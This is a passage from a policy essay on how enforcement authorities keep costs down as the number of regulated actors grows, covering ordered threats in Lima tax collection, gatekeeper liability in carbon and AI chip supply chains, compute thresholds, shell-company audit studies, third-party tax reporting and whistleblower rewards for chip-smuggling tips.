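For the other half, the district ranked taxpayers by the amount they owed and their predicted chance of paying. The top 400 received a letter with a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which the district would garnish their accounts. The next 400 received a twelve-week deadline and a warning that they could move up at any time. The rest were told what they owed and that they might move up later, but received no deadline. The district updated the groups every week, moving taxpayers up to replace those who had paid.

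The top group, which grew to 600 in June, was about twice as large as the district could have handled if nobody had paid. Kapon and colleagues explain why a group this large can make sense when people take time to pay. Suppose a city can carry out 20 collections every ten days. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, it settles 100 cases in 50 days. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60% pay because the threat is less credible, it settles 150 in the same time. In each round 20 people do not pay, which is exactly as many as the city can handle.

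Over five months, the district collected 9.2% more from the ranked taxpayers than from the others. The difference is 7.5% in a statistical model that limits the influence of a few very large payments. The district had the same budget for garnishments in each half and used almost the same number, but it needed far fewer of the other enforcement steps in the ranked half.

| | Usual procedure | Ordered threats |
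|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers notified | 4,314 | 1,573 |
| Taxpayers sent a writ | 3,620 | 1,306 |
| Taxpayers garnished | 531 | 533 |

Officials estimated that staff spent 40% of their time on the ranked half and 60% on the other. Staff from the ranked half often helped with the usual procedure, which probably reduced the measured advantage. By the model's estimate, ordering would have raised revenue by 10.8% if both halves had received the same number of writs.

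The threats worked mainly on the people who received them. Payments from the top group rose within weeks, before the district acted against them. The second group hardly responded to its warning, and the lowest group paid slightly less than similar taxpayers under the usual procedure, perhaps because they could tell from their letter that collection was not imminent. So the chain of anticipation that the theory relies on did not appear in Lima. The district gained by reusing its garnishment capacity as people paid.

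Taxpayers also overestimated some threats, which helped the district. Under the usual procedure, only 31% of the unpaid writs in one comparison led to garnishment, yet a writ raised payments about as much as being placed in the top group. An authority may therefore be able to bluff for some time. Kapon and colleagues suggest telling low-priority taxpayers less about their position, which would preserve the overestimate but is hard to reconcile with announcing the order of punishment publicly.

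The timing of garnishments also mattered. The district garnished 353 of the 371 taxpayers in the top group who had missed their deadline for first-quarter debts, but it did so 19 days late on average, which gave people time to find the money. The model predicts that a strict six-week deadline with about the same number of garnishments would have raised revenue by only 1.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

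The experiment shows that an authority with fixed capacity can achieve more by putting its threats in order. It does not show how enforcement costs change as the population grows, because the number of taxpayers stayed the same. The district also had advantages that many authorities lack. It knew exactly who owed what, and it had banned tax amnesties for two years, which made its threats more believable.

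### Who goes first

Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Fairness of Sanctions*, argue that people would see extremely high penalties as unfair, so an authority cannot rely on enormous fines while catching very few violators. This favours a published order of punishment, which makes moderate penalties effective by making them certain. But the order raises its own fairness problem, because the authority may treat two people who owe the same amount differently.

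The Lima ranking put people who were likely to pay ahead of people with similar debts who were not, because likely payers rarely have to be garnished after a threat, which leaves garnishments available for others. One version of the prediction used past payments, so taxpayers who had paid unreliably could be treated more leniently. Kapon and colleagues recognised that this might discourage payment and used a version without payment history for half of the predictions.

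A simpler ranking may work about as well. In the model, ranking taxpayers only by the size of their debts raised revenue by 12.3%, compared with 10.8% for the more complicated score, but it required 595 garnishments instead of 547. The district eventually adopted this ranking, with two rounds of 500 threats and a seven-week deadline. In the model, this version is predicted to raise revenue by 11.3% but require about 640 garnishments, roughly a fifth more than the usual procedure, so part of the gain comes from more punishment.

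Starting with the largest debts is easy to defend in public, and a regulator could likewise start with the firms that could do the most harm. In Sychrovsky and colleagues' queue of traffic offenders, the authority begins with those who have paid the least on average, so offenders can influence their place. If actors are equal in every relevant respect, a public lottery before the deadline would set the order without favouring anyone.

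### When finding violators is the costly part

The savings shrink when the authority has to inspect actors to find out whether they comply. When a taxpayer in Lima pays, the district can use the garnishment it had reserved for him on someone else. But an inspector who can make only ten visits uses them all on the first ten firms on the list, even if they all comply, so the eleventh firm knows it won't be inspected.

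Even when monitoring is fairly cheap, it can make up most of the total cost. Suppose monitoring costs $1,000 per actor, each unit of sanction capacity costs $100,000, and everyone is deterrable. With 1,000 actors, random punishment needs capacity for about 50 cases and costs $6 million in total, while a published order with ten sanctions costs $2 million. With 10,000 actors, the totals are $60 million and $11 million. Monitoring accounts for $10 million of that $11 million, because its cost grows in proportion to the number of actors while the order still needs only ten sanctions.

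Concentrating inspections can still help. Prieger and colleagues illustrate a result by the economists Lando and Shavell with shops that can each earn $300 a week from untaxed cigarettes. The fine is $2,000, and inspectors can visit 10% of shops a week. If they spread their visits evenly, the expected fine is $200 a week, less than the profit, so every shop violates. If they announce that they will visit only shops with odd street numbers, the expected fine for those shops doubles to $400, and half of all shops comply. The inspectors could deter up to two-thirds of the shops this way. The rest would remain free to violate, and some of the illegal trade would move to them. To keep two-thirds compliant, the number of visits has to grow with the number of shops.

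In a scheme that Harrington analysed in 1988, the authority checks most firms rarely and watches past violators more closely. The prospect of closer inspection gives other firms an additional reason to comply, which is useful where the law or a firm's wealth limits the fine. The number of closer checks grows with the number of past violators, but the number of ordinary checks still grows with the size of the industry.

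Prieger and colleagues caution that Harrington's conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about information and the cost of compliance. For example, ordinary checks might not deter a firm, and the only drawback of being in the watched group might be that violations are no longer profitable there. In that case, the firm may as well violate until the authority catches it. The scheme should work better if being in the watched group is itself unpleasant, for instance because frequent inspections interrupt production.

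### When firms doubt that inspectors can come

A threat also fails if actors doubt that the authority can carry it out. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector is well equipped or permanently short of the capacity to carry out audits. Even a well-equipped inspector sometimes fails to complete an audit. Each missed audit makes the firm more likely to believe that the inspector is short of capacity.

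Suppose an overstretched inspector audits a firm in 5% of months, and a well-equipped one, trying as hard as possible, does so in 50%. The firm initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its inspector is overstretched, so it expects an audit in 41% of months. After five months without an audit, it should raise that chance to 86% and expect an audit in only 11% of months. If deterring the firm takes at least a 20% monthly risk of an audit, it will now violate, even though its inspector may be well equipped and trying as hard as possible. About 3% of firms with well-equipped inspectors would go five months without an audit by chance.

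Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. More effort may not restore deterrence, because the firm cannot see effort and responds only to audits that take place. A completed audit helps even if it finds nothing. In the example, one such audit would raise the firm's estimate from 11% of months back to about 33%.

The result applies only after a long enough run of missed audits. Lukyanov does not show that firms will usually have such a run, and for patient firms the run needed to guarantee a violation can be extremely long. The model also assumes that the relationship ends once the inspector detects a violation, so it describes the loss of a licence better than a routine fine.

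Lukyanov also compares inspection systems with the same average audit rate at full effort. When the overstretched inspector manages more audits and the well-equipped one fewer, firms' expectations hold up better through a run of missed audits. An authority with an unsteady budget may therefore deter more violations with a modest audit programme it can always carry out than with an ambitious one it often has to suspend.

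## Placing the duty on a few firms that everyone depends on

An authority that inspects or threatens actors directly has to deal with all of them. It can avoid this if the actors all buy something they need from the same few firms. That stage of supply is a control point, and the law can make the firms that run it gatekeepers.

Suppose 10,000 firms buy a regulated product from five suppliers. If the authority inspects every buyer once a year at $50,000 a visit, it spends $500 million a year. If the suppliers have to check their customers instead, the authority might spend $5 million a year supervising each supplier, or $25 million in total. The suppliers might spend $1,000 a year on each customer, or $10 million. With 100,000 buyers, inspections would cost $5 billion, while supervision would still cost about $25 million and the suppliers' checks would cost $100 million. Each additional buyer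 adds $1,000 in costs instead of $50,000, and the suppliers pay it.

Gatekeepers are also easier to punish than most of their customers. The authority knows who they are, they can usually pay a large fine, and a company that owns a refinery or a chip factory can't quickly re-enter the market under another name.

### Taxing carbon at the refinery

The United States emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to about 7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2006, much of it from vehicles, boilers and power stations. Taxing each source would require an enormous number of meters. Metcalf and Weisbach calculated in *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (2009) that the government could cover 80% of emissions by taxing fossil fuels at fewer than 3,000 points, and almost 90% at a modest additional cost.

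Taxing fuel suppliers instead of users reduces the number of taxpayers most for petroleum. The United States had 247 million registered motor vehicles but only 146 refineries, so if refineries paid the tax, the number of vehicles could double without adding a taxpayer. For natural gas, the government could tax either 530 large processing plants or the 500 largest producers, which accounted for more than 93% of output. For coal, the choice hardly changes the number of taxpayers, since there were 1,438 mines and 1,470 coal-fired generating units. Metcalf and Weisbach still prefer to tax the mines, because that covers almost all American coal and the mines could also pay for the methane they release.

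A given amount of fuel releases the same amount of carbon wherever someone burns it, so the refinery can pay the tax and pass it on in the price. Drivers then have the same reason to use less petrol as if they had paid the tax themselves. A few products, such as asphalt, need an exception because nobody burns them. The remaining 20% of emissions, which include methane and nitrous oxide from many scattered sources, are harder to cover. Metcalf and Weisbach would add sources to the tax until the administrative cost of adding another outweighed the benefit, and they judge that about half of the remainder could be included.

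Governments have not always regulated at the cheapest point. When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, no existing carbon pricing scheme applied at the top of the supply chain. The European Union's scheme covered power stations and large industrial plants, possibly because this made it easier to leave out transport, where fuel taxes were already high.

A refinery also has an easier task than most gatekeepers, because it charges the same tax on every litre and doesn't need to know anything about the driver. Banks and AI chip suppliers have to tell customers apart, because only some customers would use an account or a chip to do harm.

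### What a good control point needs

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked in *Gatekeepers* when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor benefit most from it, but might be able to prevent it. These gatekeepers include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He considered such liability worthwhile only if penalizing wrongdoers directly deters too few of them and gatekeepers don't have enough private reasons to step in. Gatekeepers must also be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers wrongdoers, and the law must be able to make gatekeepers detect it at a reasonable cost.

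For an authority that wants to keep its costs down as the number of actors grows, these conditions suggest four practical tests:

- **Few operators.** The authority has to supervise every gatekeeper, and each additional one gives a violator another chance of finding a careless firm.
- **No easy substitute.** If customers can make the product themselves or buy it abroad, strict checks drive away the people they are meant to stop.
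- **Ability to see the misconduct.** A landlord may know his tenant's name and have no idea what the tenant does on a laptop.
- **A reason to refuse.** Every refusal costs the gatekeeper a sale, so something else has to outweigh the lost profit.

Failing one test can undo the benefit of passing the others. For example, a sole supplier is cheap to supervise, but if it cannot see what its customers do, it may not stop any of them from breaking the rules.

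### The AI supply chain

Four kinds of firm could act as gatekeepers for advanced AI: chip designers, chip manufacturers, cloud providers and model developers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, though Google and Amazon also design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading designs, and in 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could produce suitable chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than half of the world's cloud computing, alongside many smaller providers. About a dozen developers built the largest models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count.

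| Stage | What the firm can see | How a customer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | First buyer and number of chips | Buy from a reseller or a rival designer |
| Chip factory | Designs and production volumes | Very hard in the short term |
| Cloud provider | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long | Use another provider or own the chips |
| Model developer | Users' requests and the model's answers | Run an open-weight model |

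In AI, the firms that are hardest to bypass know the least about how their products are used. A violator cannot easily replace a chip factory, but its owner knows almost nothing about the people who eventually use the chips. A developer that hosts its own model can read a request for help with a cyberattack and refuse it, but the user may then download an open-weight model that is only some months behind. Regulating carbon at refineries avoids this trade-off because refiners don't need to know who uses their fuel or how.

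A regulator could therefore place duties on firms at more than one stage of the chip supply chain. Designers and factories could report where new chips go, which would help the regulator find data centres that no known cloud provider runs. Cloud providers could check the customers who rent the chips. This would leave out chips that companies have already sold, and those may be enough to run a model.

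The fourth test is also a problem for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have invested in leading developers that are also among their largest cloud customers, so refusing to serve one of these developers would hurt the provider as both an investor and a seller. Google also designs chips, rents them out and trains its own models on them. A rule requiring it to check its customers does not cover its own training runs, so the authority has to oversee those directly.

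### Compute thresholds as a filter

Gatekeepers can examine some customers more closely than others. A compute threshold reserves the expensive checks for models whose training uses more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

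The threshold is easy to apply because computation takes hardware and time. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, and in practice they would take longer because chips rarely run at full speed. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the developer's code or data.

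Heim and Koessler recommend the threshold only as an initial filter, since training compute is a crude measure of risk. Models above it would then undergo tests of what they can do. If recording a model's training compute cost $1,000 and testing the model cost $1 million, testing 10,000 models would cost $10 billion. If only 30 of them exceeded the threshold, recording the compute of all 10,000 and testing those 30 would cost $40 million.

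The savings shrink as more models cross the threshold. If 165 models exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, as in Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the cost in this example would rise to $175 million, even if the total number of models stayed the same. Falling computing prices are one reason more models cross the threshold. If a run at the threshold costs $10 million today and the price of computation halves every two years, the same run will cost $1.25 million in six years, which far more firms can afford. Heim and Koessler warn that the rule then burdens developers with fewer resources and becomes expensive to oversee.

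Raising the threshold would keep down the number of developers covered, but Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The regulator therefore cannot hold constant both the number of developers and the capability it covers.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much computation as the main run. They would count only the main run, because many downstream firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly and measuring it again each time is impractical. The AI Act's recitals suggest counting later training as well. The case for this is stronger than when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, because developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning after the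 main run. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would catch widely used models.

### Do gatekeepers check their customers?

All of this assumes that gatekeepers do their job. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this assumption on incorporation agents, the firms that set up and sell companies, including shell companies, which have no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, says agents must establish who really owns each company they sell.

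In 2010 and 2011, the researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 agents in more than 170 jurisdictions. In each email, they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. They counted an agent as fully compliant if it required a certified copy of a photo identity document, and partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

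| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identity document required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified document accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identity document required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Of the agents that replied in the first round, 22% asked for no identification. A customer would have had to approach an average of 11 agents to get an offer without identification in the first round, and an average of 10 in the second round ten years later. The two rounds did not cover the same agents, and Findley and colleagues consider the change too slight to carry much weight. But there was no visible improvement after a decade of stricter formal rules.

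These rates show why the number of gatekeepers matters. Suppose each gatekeeper independently has a 10% chance of being willing to serve a violator. The chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three gatekeepers and 96% with 30. A violator can keep asking until one agrees, so a market of thousands of agents offers almost no protection even if nine in ten of them are careful.

Agents in rich countries were worse at checking customers' identification than those in offshore centres with a reputation for secrecy. In the first round, a customer had to make about 10 approaches in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, to be offered a company without identification, and more than 25 offshore. American agents rarely answered, but 274 of their 660 replies made such an offer. Offshore centres had come under heavy international pressure to tighten their laws, which may explain their better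 record. Agents tend to check better where laws are stricter, but an index of the laws explains only about 17% of the variation between jurisdictions.

The researchers also randomly varied the customer's profile to see whether agents treated risky customers more strictly. Some profiles described a consultant from a country with widespread corruption who worked in government procurement. Others described a consultant from a country associated with terrorism who worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Zimmerman gives the results by profile in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*.

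| Customer's email | No identification required, agents outside the US | Refusal, agents outside the US | No identification required, US agents | Refusal, US agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk country | 8.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 12.8% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 10.1% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 12.3% | not tested | not tested |
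| Claim that the US tax authority enforces the rule | not tested | not tested | 7.6% | 9.8% |

Signs of corruption made agents outside the US less likely to reply, but did not reduce the share of emails that led to an offer of an anonymous company. Signs of terrorism did reduce that share, though about one email in eighteen still led to such an offer. Offering extra money did not lead to more of these offers. It made fewer agents insist on certified documents, but more of them refused or did not reply.

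Agents seem to have cared more about who might punish them than about the rule itself. Mentioning the FATF standard had no significant effect, but telling American agents that their own tax authority enforced the rule lowered anonymous offers from 11.1% to 7.6%. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman 2014) points out that this claim about the tax authority was false.

Banks are larger and more closely regulated than incorporation agents, and they risk heavy fines, including for breaking sanctions. In a second experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024, *Banking bad?*) set up real companies in a dozen forms and places and emailed roughly 5,000 banks to ask for accounts. The low-risk companies came from Australia and New Zealand, and the riskier ones from places such as the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. Some emails demanded secrecy, and the stated revenue ranged from $500,000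 to $30 million.

The banks answered 22.7% of the 15,563 emails, according to an earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021). Most of the silence probably did not reflect caution, since about 75% of banks had also ignored a harmless test enquiry. In the published results, the banks were slightly sensitive to risk and not at all sensitive to the amount of money on offer. The draft also reports a survey in which scholars expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

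Findley and colleagues suggest that banks treat suspicious companies much like harmless ones because employees work through the same list of documents for every customer. FATF officials have similarly complained about compliance departments that fill in forms correctly without considering the real risk. The study's results come from email correspondence, including follow-up questions about identity documents, so a bank might still look more closely before it opens an account. They are nevertheless a warning for AI, because a cloud provider could collect registration papers from every corporate customer without learning who is behind each company.

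### Careless and overcautious gatekeepers

A gatekeeper that cares only about money compares the profit from a customer with the risk of a penalty. Let m be the profit, q the probability that the customer is a violator, p the probability that the authority traces a violation back to the gatekeeper, and S the penalty. The gatekeeper refuses the customer when

q × p × S > m

Suppose that S is $10 million and p is 10%, so that serving a violator costs the gatekeeper $1 million on average.

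| Profit from the customer | Gatekeeper refuses if the chance of a violation is |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | above 1% |
| $200,000 | above 20% |
| $2 million | never high enough |

The same penalty makes the gatekeeper too strict with small customers and too lenient with large ones. It turns away a small customer that is 98% likely to be innocent, because refusing loses the gatekeeper only $10,000, though the customer may lose its whole business. If a proper check costs more than the profit, the gatekeeper has no reason to do one. A higher penalty would make it more careful with the $2 million customer, but it would also refuse more small ones. Linking the penalty to the size of the sale avoids some of these errors.

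Lawmakers also have to decide what a gatekeeper must have known to be liable. If the law punishes only those who knew about a violation, a gatekeeper is safer when it asks no questions. A presumption of knowledge removes this advantage by treating the gatekeeper as if it knew what the warning signs indicated, unless it proves that it made the required checks. This defence limits overcaution, because a firm that has checked a customer properly can serve that customer without fear of punishment. But if a complete file counts as proof, the law rewards the kind of routine that Findley and colleagues found.

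An authority could test gatekeepers by copying the experiments. If a gatekeeper accepts one violator in ten, 29 undercover applications have a 95% chance of exposing it. Testing five gatekeepers would take 145 applications, whether they serve a thousand customers or a million. The authority could also send innocent applicants to measure how often gatekeepers turn them away. Gatekeepers must not be able to tell the test customers from real ones, which would be harder to ensure when imitating a cloud provider's largest customers than when imitating buyers of a shell company.

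Losing a licence is a stronger threat than a fine for a firm that has no other business. The threat works less well when few or no other firms could take its place. An authority can close one incorporation agent among thousands without much harm to anyone else, but closing the only factory that makes a particular chip would harm every legitimate buyer. The factory's owner knows this, so a large fine or the dismissal of the responsible managers may be a more believable threat.

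Refused customers may also have nowhere else to go when there are few gatekeepers. *The New Gatekeepers* studies large firms that regulators require to police other businesses. It considers the approach promising for regulators with few resources but warns that poor design gives the firms power without accountability. A right to reasons and an appeal would protect innocent customers, but the cost of appeals will probably grow with the number of customers.

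Gatekeepers can also report a suspicious customer without refusing to serve it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that would give gatekeepers an additional duty to report their suspicions to the regulator. An innocent customer could keep its service while the regulator investigates. But the regulator would have to read the reports, and a gatekeeper that fears punishment for missing a violator has good reason to report almost everyone.

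## Using reports from third parties, informants and violators themselves

An inspector may spend days finding out something that other people already know. An employer knows what it paid a worker, an accountant may know which invoices are false, and a violator knows what it has done. If one of them tells the authority, the inspector only has to check the information.

Suppose 1% of firms violate a rule and each inspection costs $50,000. An authority that inspects at random needs about 100 inspections on average, or $5 million, to find one violator. Now suppose it receives tips, one in 20 of which is true, and reading each tip costs $500. If reading is enough to recognise the true one, the authority finds a violator for $60,000: $10,000 to read 20 tips and $50,000 for an inspection to confirm the violation. Even if it has to inspect the firms named in all 20 tips, it spends about $1 million.

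When an authority relies on reports, its costs depend on how many arrive and how many of them are true. Both vary with the sender's motive. Employers and banks report because the law requires it, informants may want a reward, and violators want a lower penalty. Unlike gatekeepers, none of them has to refuse anyone service.

### Comparing two independent records

A tax authority that has only a taxpayer's own report of his income has to audit him to find out whether he is lying. If his employer also reports his wage, a computer can compare the two figures. A worker who leaves out part of his wage is then almost certain to face questions, so a penalty slightly larger than the tax he saved is enough to deter him.

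This works only if the two records are independent. An employer usually has reason to report wages in full because it deducts them from its taxable profit, whereas the worker would gain by reporting less.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured the difference in an experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

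Danish employers, banks and pension funds report what they pay people, and their reports cover about 95% of income. The auditors found that taxpayers evaded tax on well under 1% of this income, but on roughly 40% of the income that nobody else reported. The true difference is probably larger, since auditors can easily miss cash payments that leave no record. Overall, the auditors found evasion on only a little over 2% of income. The audits and letters made people declare more self-reported income the following year but had no effect on income that third parties reported. A tax authority with such reports can concentrate its auditors on the remaining 5% of income.

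The pattern is similar in the United States. The IRS, the federal tax authority, estimated how much income taxpayers misreported in 2014 to 2016. For some kinds of income, the payer also withholds tax, deducting it before the money reaches the taxpayer.

| Reporting by third parties | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial, with withholding | Wages and salaries | 1% |
| Substantial, without withholding | Interest, dividends and pensions | 6% |
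| Some | Capital gains and partnership income | 15% |
| Little or none | Income of non-farm sole proprietors | 55% |

These rates are several years old, but CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, an analysis by a budget research group, still uses them to discuss unpaid tax in 2021. It also reports that Americans have paid 82% to 85% of the tax they owe without enforcement action since 2001, even though the tax base has grown considerably.

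The table may exaggerate the effect of reporting, because people willing to take risks may also be more likely to run their own business. But Kleven and colleagues found that having self-reported income predicted evasion far better than personal characteristics such as age and sex. This suggests that most Danish employees pay their taxes because they have little opportunity to cheat.

### How a receipt reaches the next firm

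Value-added tax (VAT) gives firms a reason to create records about each other. Suppose a bakery buys flour for $1,000 plus $200 in VAT. The bakery can deduct the $200 from the VAT it owes on its own sales only if it has a receipt, so it insists on one. The mill can then no longer hide the sale without risking a mismatch with the bakery's records. The bakery's customers cannot deduct anything, so they have no such reason to ask for a receipt.

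*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) reports two randomised experiments on this among more than 400,000 Chilean firms. In the first, the tax authority warned roughly 100,000 firms that it was monitoring them more closely. The warning had less effect on sales between firms than on sales to consumers, for which the buyer files no matching claim. Pomeranz concludes that the paper trail had already deterred much of the evasion between firms.

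In the second experiment, the authority announced audits to a random half of a group of small firms it suspected of evasion. Their suppliers then paid more VAT, while their business customers did not. A firm that expects an audit needs genuine receipts for its purchases, so its suppliers have to declare those sales. As J-PAL's *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement* points out, the effect of enforcement therefore spreads up the production chain. An authority can influence several firms by auditing one, which reduces the number of audits it needs as the economy grows.

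Taxpayers can still cheat on figures that nobody else reports. Ecuador's tax authority notified firms that had declared less revenue than appeared in other records. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that these firms then declared more revenue but also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each additional dollar, so the authority collected little extra tax.

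Two parties can also agree on the same lie. If a chip seller and a smuggler both profit from a false delivery address, their records will match. Similarly, an employer might pay part of a wage in cash and split the tax saving with the worker. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) argue in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that such agreements become fragile in large firms, because any employee can reveal them. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 99% in a firm with one employee, 37% with 100 and less than 1% with 500. An industry of large employers is therefore easier to monitor than one with the same number of workers in tiny firms.

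### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Collusion is even more tempting when the third party works for the firm it reports on. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group continued to hire its own auditors. In the other:

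- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked for factories in both groups reported more honestly under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people. Factories under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution, mainly those that had been polluting the most.

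Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they could not determine how much each contributed. An authority that copied only the random assignment might get a weaker result. The fees and repeat measurements also cost money for every additional factory, although the authority could recover this by charging all factories for the central fund. Its own staff would then mainly check the auditors, who are fewer than the factories and each report on several.

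### Paying informants a share of the penalty

Some violations leave no second record, but employees, former partners or competitors may know about them. They often have good reason to stay silent. Suppose an employee expects that reporting her firm would cost her $1 million in future pay. If her report has a 10% chance of leading to a $20 million penalty, and she would receive 20% of it, her expected reward is $400,000, so she would be better off financially saying nothing. A 30% chance would raise the expected reward to $1.2 million, and protection against dismissal would reduce her expected loss.

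A reward also raises the amount a violator must pay to keep insiders quiet. If any of several insiders could earn $2 million with a successful report, the firm may have to offer each of them about that much. A violation that gains the firm $10 million would no longer be profitable if five insiders demanded this amount. A violation that only one person knows about is much easier to hide.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. These awards come from a fund financed by violators' penalties. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, credits the programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. The SEC might have collected some of that money anyway, since it would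 have discovered some of the violations without a tip.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the programme received about 27,000 tips that year and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. A year earlier, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to the *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Informants therefore cannot easily predict how much they will receive. One person in 2025 identified key witnesses and documents and saved staff significant time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money from the violator.

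Paying informants a share of the penalty can also encourage them to delay reporting, since a longer fraud may lead to a larger penalty. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 because informants had delayed unreasonably, and another four because the informants had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Excluding such people from awards would lose information, since accomplices often know the most.

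### Rewards for tips on chip smuggling

Congress is considering a similar programme for US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces these controls. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would reward original information that leads to a fine for any export control violation, even if it has nothing to do with chips. Its main terms are:

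- Informants would receive 10% to 30% of the fine collected. They would not have to be US citizens.
- They could report anonymously, but might have to reveal their identity to claim a reward.
- BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, would have to open a formal investigation.
- Employees who suffer retaliation could sue for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs.
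- Fines from cases that depend on tips would go into a fund for rewards and for reviewing further tips.

IAPS expects the programme to pay for itself. This is plausible when an informant exposes a large manufacturer that can pay, but less so when the violator is a shell company that disappears before BIS can collect. A tip that stops a shell company's shipment might prevent more harm than one that leads to a large fine, yet the informant would get no reward. People who handle a firm's compliance or internal audits, and who may know the most, would generally have to report internally first and wait 120 days to qualify for a reward. The bill makes exceptions, for example if they reasonably believe that the firm is obstructing an investigation.

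The Senate passed the whistleblower bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In early December, congressional leaders were preparing to attach other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* names three of these measures, and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists four candidates. Neither includes the whistleblower bill, so it probably still needs its own vote in the full House.

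### A lower penalty for confessing

Violators have the best information about their own conduct. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can obtain this information by setting the penalty for confessing slightly below the penalty a violator would otherwise expect. Violators then gain a little by confessing, while deterrence stays about as strong as before.

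For example, suppose 100 chemical spills occur in a river each year. Investigating a spill costs $50,000 and identifies the polluter half the time, and the penalty is $2 million. A polluter that stays silent expects to lose $1 million, so it does slightly better by confessing if the fine for that is $990,000. If the polluters confess to 60 spills, the authority has to investigate only the other 40, and its investigation costs fall from $5 million to $2 million. It still has to investigate those 40 as thoroughly as before, because polluters confess only if they think they might otherwise be caught.

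Confessions save much less when nobody knows that a violation has taken place, because they reduce the cost of proving violations more than the cost of looking for them. Suppose again that a regulator has to inspect just over 5% of 10,000 firms a year to deter violations. If 100 firms confess, the regulator can leave them out of the sample, but it still has to inspect the remaining firms at the same rate. It therefore saves only about five inspections, or $250,000.

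The penalty for confessing also has to exceed the gain from the violation. If a firm can earn $1 million by breaking the rule and then confess for a reduced penalty of $100,000, it still comes out $900,000 ahead.

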